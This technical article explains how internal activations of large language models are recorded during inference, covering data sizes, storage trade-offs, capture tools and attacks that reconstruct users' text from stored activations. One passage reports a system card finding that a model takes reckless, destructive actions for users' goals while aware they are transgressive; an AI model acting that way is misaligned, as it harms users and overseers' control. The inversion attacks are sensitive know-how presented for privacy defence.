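# Recording and interpreting the internals of large language models during inference

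## What a language model computes at inference and what can be recorded

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Training sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers. Inference is the running of the trained network with those weights fixed. The user sees only the output tokens, but a large network computes millions of intermediate numbers to produce each one. Researchers record some of these numbers to find out how the model arrived at an answer, or to catch a harmful answer before it is complete.

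Internal telemetry means the intermediate values a model computes during inference, recorded for immediate or later use. People often confuse it with system metrics and with input and output logs, neither of which contains these values. System metrics describe the machine, such as its latency, GPU load and memory use. The usual monitoring tools collect these metrics, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* for vLLM, a popular serving engine (software that runs a model fast for many users at once). Input and output logs hold the prompt and the reply, including any "reasoning" text the model writes before its answer. This text is output, made of sampled tokens like the rest of the reply, though readers sometimes take it for a view of the internals.

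### One token's path through the network

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic structure. Many of the largest are also mixtures of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight MoE model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a useful example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its full dimensions. It has 61 layers and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used to process each token.

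Each token is represented as an integer, its position in a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. The model uses this integer to look up an embedding, a vector of 7,168 numbers. The embedding is the initial value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is any vector computed at one place in the network for one token. The residual stream is an obvious activation to record because at layer 30, for example, it contains the sum of everything the first 30 layers have contributed to that token.

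Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from attention and then from a feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query vector for the current token and scores it against a key vector for each token so far, including the current one. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, using the formula softmax(q·k / √192) in DeepSeek-V3, and then uses those weights to sum the tokens' value vectors. DeepSeek-V3 does this in 128 parallel heads per layer, each with its own parameters. The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. DeepSeek-V3 stores them in compressed form, and a researcher who copies a token's compressed entry can rebuild all 128 heads' keys and values from it with the model's published matrices.

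The feed-forward part is one ordinary network in the first three layers. In the other 58, it consists of 256 routed experts and one shared expert that always runs. A router scores each routed expert i by sᵢ = sigmoid(u·eᵢ), where u is the token's activation and eᵢ is a learned vector for that expert. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small correction that evens out the load, and weights each by its share of the eight scores. The other 248 experts compute nothing for this token, so only their scores can be recorded.

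After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The software samples a token from these probabilities and feeds it back into the model as the next input.

Some designs add a lookup memory, a learned table whose rows the model fetches during inference and mixes into the residual stream. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Engram. DeepSeek has since built it into a released model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion Engram parameters beside a backbone of 552 billion. The module hashes the last two, three and four tokens to get row numbers. It compares the fetched rows with the residual stream to compute a gate between 0 and 1, then adds the rows' contribution scaled by that gate. The row numbers depend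 only on the text, so anyone with the transcript and the hash function can compute them without running the model. The gate depends on the model's state at that moment, so recording it is more informative.

Other designs have fast weights, which are weights or matrix states that the model updates from the current input and normally discards afterwards. In a simple version, each head keeps a matrix S and replaces it at every token with S + vkᵀ, where k and v are the token's key and value. Unlike the KV cache, which adds an entry per token and keeps the old ones, this update overwrites the matrix, so its value at token 500 is lost at token 501 unless someone has copied it. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have no fast weights.

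The sizes below are for DeepSeek-V3, except where the table names another model.

| Stop | Recordable quantity | Size for one token | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Token ID | 1 integer | Discrete, fixed by the text |
| Residual stream | Activation | 7,168 numbers at each layer | Continuous vector |
| Attention | Queries | 128 × 192 per layer | Continuous vectors |
| Attention | Attention weights | 128 × tokens so far, per layer | Continuous |
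| KV cache | New compressed entry | 576 numbers per layer | Changing state that grows |
| Router | Scores for all experts | 256 per MoE layer | Continuous vector |
| Router | Routing decision | 8 expert numbers and 8 weights per MoE layer | Discrete choice with weights |
| Experts | Activations inside the experts that ran | 9 × 2,048 per MoE layer | Continuous vectors |
| Lookup memory (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | Row numbers, fetched rows, gates | 24 integers, 6,144 numbers and 4 gates in each of 2 modules | Discrete rows fixed by the text; continuous gates |
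| Fast weights (other designs) | State matrix | Depends on the design | Changing state that the model overwrites |
| Output | Logits and sampled token | About 128,000 numbers and 1 integer | Continuous vector, then discrete choice |

Recent models depart from this plan in ways that affect recording. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream widened to several parallel streams, each a vector, with the update X′ = BX + C·F(AX). The layer F receives AX, a single mixture of the streams, and the matrices B and C determine how the old streams and the layer's output combine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has four such streams of 5,120 numbers each, so "the residual stream at layer 10" could mean all 20,480 numbers or only the 5,120 that the layer received.

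In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 attends to only part of its context. For each query, it selects 512 entries from the long-range cache and combines them with the 128 most recent tokens. This selection is a discrete choice worth recording. By contrast, the model's first few layers assign experts by a fixed hash of the token ID, so a routing log from those layers adds no information beyond the transcript.

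### Why the values vanish

Inference has two phases. The model first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decode). DeepSeek served V3 on separate groups of GPUs, at least 32 for prefill and at least 320 for decode, so a complete record of one exchange requires data from both groups.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also treats the two phases differently inside the network. Most prompt tokens pass through only the lower 20 of its 40 layers, and only the last 128 run through the upper half. The model derives the upper layers' long-range keys and values directly from the output of layer 20. The earlier tokens therefore have no activation at layer 30, for example, and a researcher who wants one would have to run the model differently from its developer.

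A serving engine also processes many users' requests in batches, so one tensor, or block of numbers, holds rows from different users. A copy of the tensor is useless without a record of which request and token each row came from. If the operator has split the model across several GPUs, each GPU may hold only a slice of each token's vector.

The engine keeps almost none of these intermediate values. GPU memory is scarce, and the engine uses whatever is free for the KV cache and larger batches, so it overwrites most values as soon as the next operation has used them. In tests by Yu and colleagues, vLLM needed about 7 milliseconds per generated token for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and most intermediate values last for only a fraction of that time. Some never reach the GPU's main memory, because fast attention routines process the attention weights in small blocks and do not write out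 the full set.

The standard way to save a value is with a hook, which is code attached to a point in the network that copies or changes the values passing through it. For speed, an inference engine can record a fixed sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replay it. Ordinary Python hooks work poorly with CUDA graphs because Python code can't run between the operations during replay.

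The KV cache is the exception because it can be kept after a request ends. DeepSeek stores the long-range part of V4.1-Flash's cache on solid-state drives or in host memory for at least 72 hours, so that later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it instead of recomputing it. This reuse makes recording harder, because the engine skips most of the computation for the cached tokens and hooks have nothing to copy from the skipped steps.

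### Recorded value, derived quantity, interpretation

Suppose a researcher records the residual stream at layer 40 for the last token of a prompt. The result is a vector of 7,168 numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict one property from activations, can turn the vector into a score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a trained dictionary, can rewrite the vector as a few active features out of many thousands or millions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something describable, such as a topic or a tone.

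Scores and features are calculated from recorded values. Training the probe on different examples changes the score, even though the recorded value stays the same. Saying that the model "recognised the request as dangerous" is an interpretation, and a high score alone does not establish it, partly because a single vector carries many overlapping features. A causal test, in which the researcher changes the internal value and observes whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, provides better support.

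Published findings often include only the interpretation. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Aware" is an interpretation of some quantity computed from activations. It may well be right, but judging it requires knowing which layer the activations came from, how the analysts named the features, and what happened to the behaviour when they changed those features.

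### Who can record what

With open weights, anyone who has the hardware can record every quantity in the table that the model computes, though this may require changing the software to save values it normally doesn't. DeepSeek has published the weights of V4.1-Flash, but few individuals own machines that could hold them. Researchers without such machines can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs their experiments on the internals of models it hosts. Hugging Face's standard generation tools can return hidden states (the residual stream at layer boundaries), attention weights and logits, but recording queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations requires added code.

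Only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer gives access to, can record its internals. An ordinary commercial API returns only a small part of what is in the table's last row: text, token counts and, in some cases, the log-probabilities of a few leading candidates for each token.

Outsiders learn about the rest from the developers' own accounts. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names three tools that it used experimentally in its alignment assessment: SAE features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, gives more detail for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two-thirds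 of the way up the network, and that the labelled features included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These accounts describe how Anthropic assessed its models, so they don't show how much a developer records from live traffic.

Anyone recording a model's internals first has to decide how much overhead to accept. In one prefill test by Yu and colleagues, a small set of capture points added 13 to 32 percent overhead, and switching on all 325 added 575 percent or more. The next steps are to capture the data and then check that the record matches what the model would have done unobserved, because even a hook that only copies values can alter the result. On a small Qwen model running in 16-bit arithmetic, copying the queries and keys changed the output slightly because the compiler could no longer merge the operations on either side of the hook. Interpretation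 comes last and depends on these three earlier steps.

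## How much data there is and what to keep

A token ID takes 4 bytes, but a full record of what DeepSeek-V3 computes for that token can exceed 100 MB. Researchers therefore keep only a small part of the internals, and they usually have to choose it before they know what questions they will want to answer.

### Bytes per token

The size of a signal is the number of places recorded, times the number of values at each place, times the bytes per value. For the residual stream this is L × d × b, where L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector and b the bytes per value. At 16-bit precision (2 bytes per value), DeepSeek-V3 produces 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes per token, or 0.87 MB. The table below gives the sizes of other signals, calculated from the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Its last column shows the total for a service that processes a billion tokens a day.

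| Signal | Values for one token | Bytes for one token | A billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 1 (4 bytes) | 4 bytes | 4 GB |
| Expert numbers | 58 MoE layers × 8 | 928 bytes | 0.93 TB |
| Router scores, all experts | 58 × 256 | 30 KB | 30 TB |
| Compressed KV cache entries | 61 layers × 576 | 70 KB | 70 TB |
| Logits | about 128,000 | 0.26 MB | 0.26 PB |
| Residual stream | 61 × 7,168 | 0.87 MB | 0.87 PB |
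| Activations inside experts | 58 × 9 × 2,048 | 2.1 MB | 2.1 PB |
| Queries | 61 × 128 heads × 192 | 3.0 MB | 3.0 PB |
| Attention weights at 8,192 tokens of context | 61 × 128 × 8,192 | 128 MB | 128 PB |

Attention weights take the most space because every head computes one number for each token so far. Each token near the start of a document needs less than 128 MB, but a document of 8,192 tokens still needs 524 GB in total. Recording even the residual stream would require the service to write about 10 GB every second. Expert numbers take little space by comparison, and because there are only 256 experts, each number fits in one byte, which halves the figure to 464 bytes.

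Anyone who has the model's weights can recompute much of the data in the table, so not all of it needs saving. The attention weights take 128 MB per token, but they can be computed from the queries and the KV cache, which together take about 3.1 MB. Similarly, the logits (256 KB) can be computed from the final vector (14 KB). In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the row numbers, fetched rows and gates of the lookup memory take about 25 KB per token, but only the eight gates, which total 16 bytes, need saving.

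### What projects have stored

The largest published figures come from projects that trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need billions of activations as training data. *Gemma Scope* (2024) trained open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models on activations from three places in each layer (the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream), stored at 4 bytes per value. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens, or roughly 14 KB per token. Those from all three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models took up about 17 PiB (19 PB in the table's decimal units).

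The successor, Gemma Scope 2, stored nearly six times as much data, approximately 110 PB according to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The data was used to train SAEs at the same three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with several related kinds of dictionary (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, technical paper, 2025). The text came from the models' pretraining distribution and from public chat datasets. The same 110 PB would hold about four months of DeepSeek-V3's residual stream at a billion tokens a day, or less than one day of its attention weights at 8,192 tokens of context.

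Smaller jobs are manageable. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms gives a size of 268 MB for 8,000 tokens at four layers of Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states are vectors of 4,096 numbers. Hidden states extracted this way are usually used to train a small draft model, which speeds up generation by guessing the large model's next tokens. Yu and colleagues measured how much writing such data to a database slowed a 4-billion-parameter model as it generated replies to 640 synthetic requests. Saving the hidden states and logits to disk lengthened the run from 384 to 403 seconds, about 5 percent. That delay is minor for a job of this size, but over months of traffic the accumulated volume of data becomes the main problem.

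### Recording less, and what each cut loses

Saving one layer of DeepSeek-V3 instead of all 61 reduces the residual stream to 14 KB per token, or 14 TB for a billion tokens. The researcher then can't tell at what depth a property appeared, and may have picked a layer where it is hard to detect. Some features are also spread over several layers, so a dictionary trained on one layer captures them only partly. Crosscoders are one kind of dictionary that spans layers. McDougall and colleagues used four layers for theirs, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth. Saving four layers of DeepSeek-V3 would take 57 KB per token.

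Saving fewer positions cuts the volume further. A common choice is to save only the vector at the last token of the prompt, since the model's first output token depends directly on it. In a 1,000-token exchange, this reduces the data a thousandfold, but readers can no longer tell which part of the text produced the signal, and anything that arose later in the reply is missing.

Pooling combines the vectors from many positions into one. If a signal appears on 3 tokens of a 500-token reply, averaging reduces it to 3/500 of its strength, which may be too little to notice against the normal variation between replies. Taking the highest probe score over the reply keeps the peak score but loses its position. It also requires having the probe before the vectors are discarded, whereas an average can be saved and probed later.

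Lowering precision is probably the safest way to reduce storage, at least from 32 bits to 16. *Gemma Scope* stored activations and trained its SAEs in 32-bit precision, then found that running both the model and the SAEs in a 16-bit format made a negligible difference to how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. That suggests 16-bit storage would have served most users at half the size. Going to 8 bits halves the size again, but the effect on the intended analysis needs checking first, particularly if the analysis compares two nearly identical runs.

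An SAE allows a larger reduction because only a few of its features are active on any token. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once. If a DeepSeek-V3 dictionary had 100 active features per token, storing each one's index in 4 bytes and its strength in 2 would take 600 bytes per token per layer, instead of 14,336.

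The loss is harder to measure here than with the other cuts. An SAE reconstructs the activation only approximately, and what it misses cannot be recovered from the list of active features. *Gemma Scope* measured how much worse the model's predictions became when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Predictions worsened more for the residual stream than for attention or feed-forward outputs. Of the types of text tested, the SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because their training text was mostly English. A log of active features may therefore be least faithful on unusual traffic, which is often what an investigator cares about. Training a better SAE later would not help, because it would need the original activations as input.

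Keeping only probe scores takes even less space. Ten scores at 2 bytes each take 20 bytes per token, or 20 GB for a billion tokens. But if someone later finds that a probe was responding to the wrong thing, such as the length of the prompt, its scores are useless and there are no saved activations to rescore.

The remaining option is to record only some requests. The capture tool by Yu and colleagues can do this automatically when data arrives faster than the link between GPU and host can carry it. One setting drops the requests that joined the batch most recently, to keep those likely to finish soon. Another gives priority to requests that match a pattern, such as a particular opening phrase. Neither setting produces a random sample. The first underrepresents busy periods, and anyone computing statistics from the record has to allow for that.

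Random sampling avoids this bias but misses rare events. If ten requests in a million show some dangerous behaviour and the operator records 1 percent of requests at random, the chance of recording none of the ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. An operator could instead score every request with a probe and save full vectors for those with high scores, plus a small random sample. The random sample matters because the high-scoring requests include none of the cases the probe missed.

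These cuts multiply, so recording four layers at 8 bits for 1 percent of requests would reduce DeepSeek-V3's residual record from 0.87 PB to 0.29 TB a day.

### Storing the tokens and recomputing the rest

The main alternative is to store the token IDs and run the model again when somebody wants its internals. With fixed weights, the token sequence determines every quantity in the table, up to small numerical differences between runs. The log must contain the whole sequence, including the system prompt and any formatting tokens the user never saw. It must also identify the weights after any fine-tuning, the numerical precision and the serving configuration. Sampling settings are unnecessary because the sampled tokens are already in the log.

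Rerunning a transcript is also faster than generating it, since the model can process a finished reply in parallel as part of the prompt. Schmitt-Ulms describes vLLM's extraction feature as saving hidden states only for prompt tokens, so resubmitting the transcript is the natural way to get them for a reply. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, a plain rerun would produce no upper-layer activations for most of a long reply, because the model's upper layers skip most prompt tokens.

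Whether to store activations or recompute them depends mainly on how much of the data people will reuse. Let S be the cost of storing a set of activations for the planned period, and R the cost of regenerating the whole set once. Let f be the expected number of reuses, so that revisiting a tenth of the data once counts as 0.1. Storage is cheaper when S < f × R. *Gemma Scope* estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. At that ratio, storage is cheaper once people expect to reuse about 10 percent of the data, and possibly less. The *Gemma Scope* team trained many dictionaries of different widths and sparsities on the same activations, so f was well above 1 and storage was clearly the right choice. For an operator who investigates one conversation in 10,000, f is 0.0001, so the operator should recompute.

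The ratio changes with the model and the hardware. In a model without experts, doubling the width roughly quadruples the work of a forward pass but only doubles the size of each activation, so storage has a greater advantage in wide models. A slow disk can still make regenerating activations the better choice. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 GiB per second, and the developers built shared servers so that several training jobs could use each read. They say regenerating activations during training would be better if disk space is limited, fast reading is impossible, or the training settings are known in advance and one pass is enough. For draft models, Schmitt-Ulms says some teams save activations to disk before training begins, and others send each batch straight from the serving engine to the training process.

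Recomputing the vectors later can't help a filter that has to act before the reply is finished. It is also impossible if the developer has deleted the old weights, and it may not reproduce an error that came from the serving engine. For most other investigations of past traffic, storing a token log and a copy of the model costs far less than storing the vectors.

### Recovering the text from the activations

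A log of activation vectors can reveal users' text, as a token log does. Several studies since 2025 have shown that an attacker can turn activations back into words, at least when the attacker has a good deal of information about the model. Some systems rely on the assumption that nobody can do this. In split inference, for example, a user's device runs the first layers and sends only activations to a server.

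*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different vectors. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors in a model with weights θ. If the network consists of smooth (real-analytic) operations, h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in it. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first case. The rest of the proof shows that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the thin set.

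Rounding and a router's hard choice of experts introduce jumps that the proof doesn't allow for, so the tests are better evidence than the proof for real systems. The researchers compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tried.

An algorithm called SIPIT recovers a prompt from its recorded vectors. It can work from left to right because a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker runs a copy of the model and tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first recorded vector, then does the same for each later token, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts exactly from versions of Mistral-7B and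 Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, taking about two minutes per prompt on Mistral and nine on Llama. It tried less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average.

SIPIT needs the model's weights and the vectors for every position at a known layer. In principle, the vector at the last position is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing this to future work.

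A slower method, described in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), also makes few mistakes. It adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the recorded state, then picks a nearby token. In tests on GPT-2 with ten-token prompts, using more steps and more candidates raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 66.9 to 97.5 percent, at 15 to 28 seconds per token. Most failures were on common function words, which usually matter little to an attacker, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker can also tell when it has failed, because running a wrong token through the model produces an error many orders of magnitude larger than the right token does.

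These were short prompts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer ones and considered an outside safety auditor who receives internal states legitimately, keeps them and reconstructs the text later. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the attack recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. It recovered none of the long prompts in that set of tests exactly, but an approximate reconstruction can still reveal someone's medical history. One reconstruction had "boyfriend" in place of "friend" but kept most of the surrounding story. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack exactly recovered 64 percent of the longest coding prompts in one benchmark and 50 percent in another. It also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where it was seven times slower than on the smaller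 Llama.

This attack was less accurate at deeper layers. On prompts of up to 63 tokens in Llama-2, it recovered 53 percent exactly at layer 2, 32 percent at layer 16 and 4 percent at layer 32, the last. SIPIT's running time rose only slightly with depth. Dong and colleagues adjust the whole prompt at once by gradient descent, which becomes unstable in deep networks, but SIPIT checks one token at a time. The lower scores at depth therefore reflect the search method more than how much text the vectors contain.

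An attacker without the weights can still recover text from internal states if the model returns the states for text the attacker supplies. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model on pairs of states and text to translate states back into text, and it reached an F1 of 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. The attack works less well when the users' text differs from the training text. They tested four defences (lower precision, randomly zeroed values, noise in the input embeddings, and calibrated noise as used in differential privacy), and none stopped this attack without badly degrading the attacked model's performance.

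Other parts of the record can also reveal the input. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reconstructs input from a stored KV cache. Its simplest attack inverts the matrix that produced the keys or values, and works mainly on the first layer of models with ordinary multi-head attention. A second attack avoids that limit by trying tokens in a local copy of the model and comparing the resulting cache entries with the stored ones. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) recovers hidden prompts from next-token probabilities over several steps of generation, so a log of output probabilities is also sensitive.

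The published attacks mostly target small or medium-sized models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, and they take more time and memory on larger models. Decoding a full day of vectors stolen from a service would also be expensive. These limits give little protection to a particular person whose conversation an attacker wants to read.

### Retention and outside access

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that systems storing them should meet the same data-protection duties as systems storing the prompt itself, though they note that regulators have not yet fully addressed the question. The Hamburg data protection commissioner has argued that a model's weights are not personal data, but that opinion concerned training data, not activations computed from a user's prompt.

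Whatever regulators decide, the technical results are reason enough to give vectors the same access rules and deletion dates as the conversations they came from. When a user asks an operator to delete a chat, the operator should also delete its activations and any stored cache entries, which is possible only if each record includes the ID of the request that produced it. Feature lists and probe scores need similar care even if nobody can rebuild the text from them, because a high score for a medical topic stored with an account number is itself private information. Recomputing activations when they are needed, instead of storing them, leaves one sensitive store to protect rather than two.

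Encryption-like schemes protect the data from thieves. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of serving systems, describes KV-Cloak, which scrambles cached keys and values with a reversible matrix operation. KV-Cloak's developers report that attackers then recover only noise, with negligible loss of accuracy. But anyone analysing the values must first unscramble them, so the scheme doesn't protect the data from an auditor with legitimate access.

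Giving an outside auditor activations without the transcripts is therefore close to giving them the transcripts. The operator could run the auditor's probe on its own machines and release only the scores, but the auditor would have to trust that the operator ran it properly. If the auditor needs full activation vectors, it can supply its own prompts or use public ones, so that no customer's text is involved.

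## Capturing activations from a running model

A serving engine overwrites most activations within a few milliseconds, so recording software has to copy them almost as soon as the model computes them. This is hard to do without slowing the model down. On one small Qwen model, one recording tool made a decode step about 5 percent longer, and another made it 117 percent longer.

### From the GPU to storage

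Suppose a researcher wants the residual stream after layer 20 for every request on a server. A hook at that point receives the whole tensor, which has one row for each token in the current batch, and copies it to a staging buffer (memory reserved for captured data). The copy is quick if the buffer is on the GPU. An H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU, can move two to three terabytes a second within its memory.

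The data then has to cross the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the host (the CPU and its memory). On an H100 this link carries at most about 64 GB a second in each direction. One such link could transfer DeepSeek-V3's full residual stream for about 70,000 tokens a second, but its attention weights for only 500 tokens a second at a context length of 8,192 tokens. Fast transfers also need pinned memory, host memory that the operating system can't move or swap to disk, and a machine can spare only a limited amount of it.

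The host receives a block of unlabelled bytes. The software has to restore the tensor's shape and number format, then match each row to its request and token position. It can then split the block by request and write each piece to a file or database under its request ID.

### Why ordinary PyTorch hooks are slow

Most open models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a researcher attach a function to any module, such as a layer or a feed-forward block, and calls that function with the module's inputs and outputs each time the module runs. This takes a few lines of code and works on almost any model. But the function receives only the values that enter or leave the module, so recording a value computed partway through requires editing the model's code.

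These hooks slow the model in two ways. The CPU normally queues GPU operations well ahead of time, but a hook that copies a tensor straight to the host makes the CPU wait for the copy to finish, and the GPU can run out of work. Hooks also prevent the engine from replaying CUDA graphs, so the CPU has to launch every operation separately, which is known as eager mode.

Yu and colleagues measured both effects on Qwen3-1.7B while testing DMI-Lib, the capture tool they built. They ran one prefill step on 64 prompts of 128 tokens, then ten decode steps. The table shows how much time each method added to a step.

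| Method | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's built-in output of hidden states and logits | 106% | 11% |
| DMI-Lib with Python callbacks in place of its GPU buffer | 22% | 64% |
| PyTorch forward hooks | 114% | 117% |
| DMI-Lib in full | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Hugging Face's built-in output barely changes the computation, but it makes the model wait for each transfer. The wait is long in prefill, which produces a lot of data at once, and short in decode. With Python callbacks, nearly all of DMI-Lib's overhead came from slower computation. The slowdown was greater in decode because its operations are so short that launching them one by one takes a large share of the time.

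In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found a similar slowdown when they changed activations instead of recording them. They added a steering vector, meant to shift the model's behaviour, at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with plain vLLM, the average time between tokens rose by 154 percent with NNsight and 443 percent with TransformerLens, two research libraries that run models in eager mode. It rose by 1.2 percent with their own system, OrigaMI, which puts the added operation inside the CUDA graph.

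### Recording inside the CUDA graph

DMI-Lib also works inside the CUDA graph. With two lines of code, a researcher can add a small module called a HookPoint anywhere the model's code holds a PyTorch tensor. The HookPoint contains a custom GPU operation that copies the tensor and passes the original on unchanged. The engine records this operation in the graph with the model's own operations, so every replay repeats it without running Python. Yu and colleagues found that most HookPoints left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, though a few changed it slightly.

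The copies go into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the software fills in order and then reuses from the beginning. A fixed block suits a CUDA graph, which uses the same memory addresses at every replay. It also keeps captured data out of the memory set aside for the KV cache. Because the buffer takes up GPU memory, a 2 GB ring on an 80 GB H100 reduced the largest batch that a compiled Qwen3-14B could run from 124 requests to 116.

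After each copy, the GPU writes a 64-byte entry with the position and length of the new data to a second, much smaller ring, which the CPU can check with little overhead. A thread on the host checks for new entries and transfers several tensors at a time to pinned memory while the GPU continues with the next operations. Another thread then moves the data to ordinary memory, which frees the pinned memory for the next transfer.

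DMI-Lib matches the data to requests without involving the GPU. The requests in the engine's batch and the HookPoints that will run are known before each step, so DMI-Lib queues the request IDs, token ranges and tensor shapes in the order the HookPoints will run. The tensors arrive in the same order, and DMI-Lib matches each one to the next entry in the queue.

Attention weights need a different approach, because fast attention routines never write them out in full. OrigaMI replaces the standard routine with a modified version, FlashInspect, which saves only the weights above a chosen threshold. FlashInspect works through the keys in blocks and keeps a running total of their scores. A key's share of the total can only fall as later keys are added, so FlashInspect can discard any key already below the threshold. It checks the remaining keys again at the end.

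Since a token's attention weights sum to one, a threshold of 0.01 keeps at most 100 of them per head, however long the context is, but it misses attention spread thinly over many tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of about 16,000 tokens, exporting the weights this way added 4.9 percent to the time between tokens, compared with 22.7 percent for recomputing them.

In-graph capture can also fail without any visible error. vLLM saves compiled graphs for reuse, and a graph compiled without the capture operation generates text normally but records nothing. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a monitoring system that adds its capture settings to the label vLLM uses to look up saved graphs, so that vLLM can't load a graph compiled with different settings. If the capture still doesn't run, the system refuses the request. The setup example in ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the public code repository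 for DMI-Lib, turns off vLLM's cache of compiled graphs.

### How much DMI-Lib slows a model

In their main tests, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on one H100 using Hugging Face's software. The models answered 500 requests sampled from two collections of real chatbot conversations. With seven hooks per layer, or 224 to 280 per model, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8 percent overhead. PyTorch hooks at the same points added 34 to 60 percent, and NNsight added 54 to 71 percent. NNsight also ran out of memory on Qwen3-14B at a batch size of 64.

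Recording only one hidden state per layer and the final outputs narrowed the gap in overhead between DMI-Lib and the alternatives. DMI-Lib then added 1.0 to 3.3 percent, and the best alternative, a hand-written generation loop that returned hidden states and logits, added 20 to 42.5 percent.

Every method sent its data to host memory, and DMI-Lib's database also ran in memory, so these tests measure the overhead of capturing and transferring data more than the overhead of storing it.

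Yu and colleagues also tested live serving on vLLM, with requests arriving at random at average rates of 1 to 256 a second. All methods recorded the hidden states of every layer. DMI-Lib added less than 10 percent to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The debugging output of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, roughly doubled the time per token at low request rates. As the request rate rose, its delay before the first token also began to grow much sooner than DMI-Lib's.

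These results are strong for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but DMI-Lib is still a research preview. In mid-2026 it supported the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families on Hugging Face and vLLM, and its developers were working on support for SGLang, another serving engine. Anyone using it on a large mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 would have to add and test support for that model.

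### When the data exceeds what the link can carry

Asynchronous transfer works only while the link keeps up with the model on average. If the link falls too far behind, the ring fills and the software has to either stop the model or discard data. This happened in the prefill test by Yu and colleagues mentioned earlier, where switching on all 325 hooks, including those for attention weights, raised the overhead to between 575 and 726 percent. A larger ring only delayed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks had an even higher overhead of 807 percent.

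The simplest way to reduce overhead is to record fewer signals. Hooks that the researcher switches off before the run add no copy operation to the graph, so they have almost no overhead. When Yu and colleagues varied the set of hooks, DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4 to 16.9 percent, compared with 27.6 to 300 percent for PyTorch hooks.

A researcher who later changes the hooks may have to restart the engine to record a new graph. Blum and colleagues measured restart times of 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and about a minute for larger models such as Qwen3-32B. OrigaMI avoids the restart by disabling individual operations in the existing graph within microseconds.

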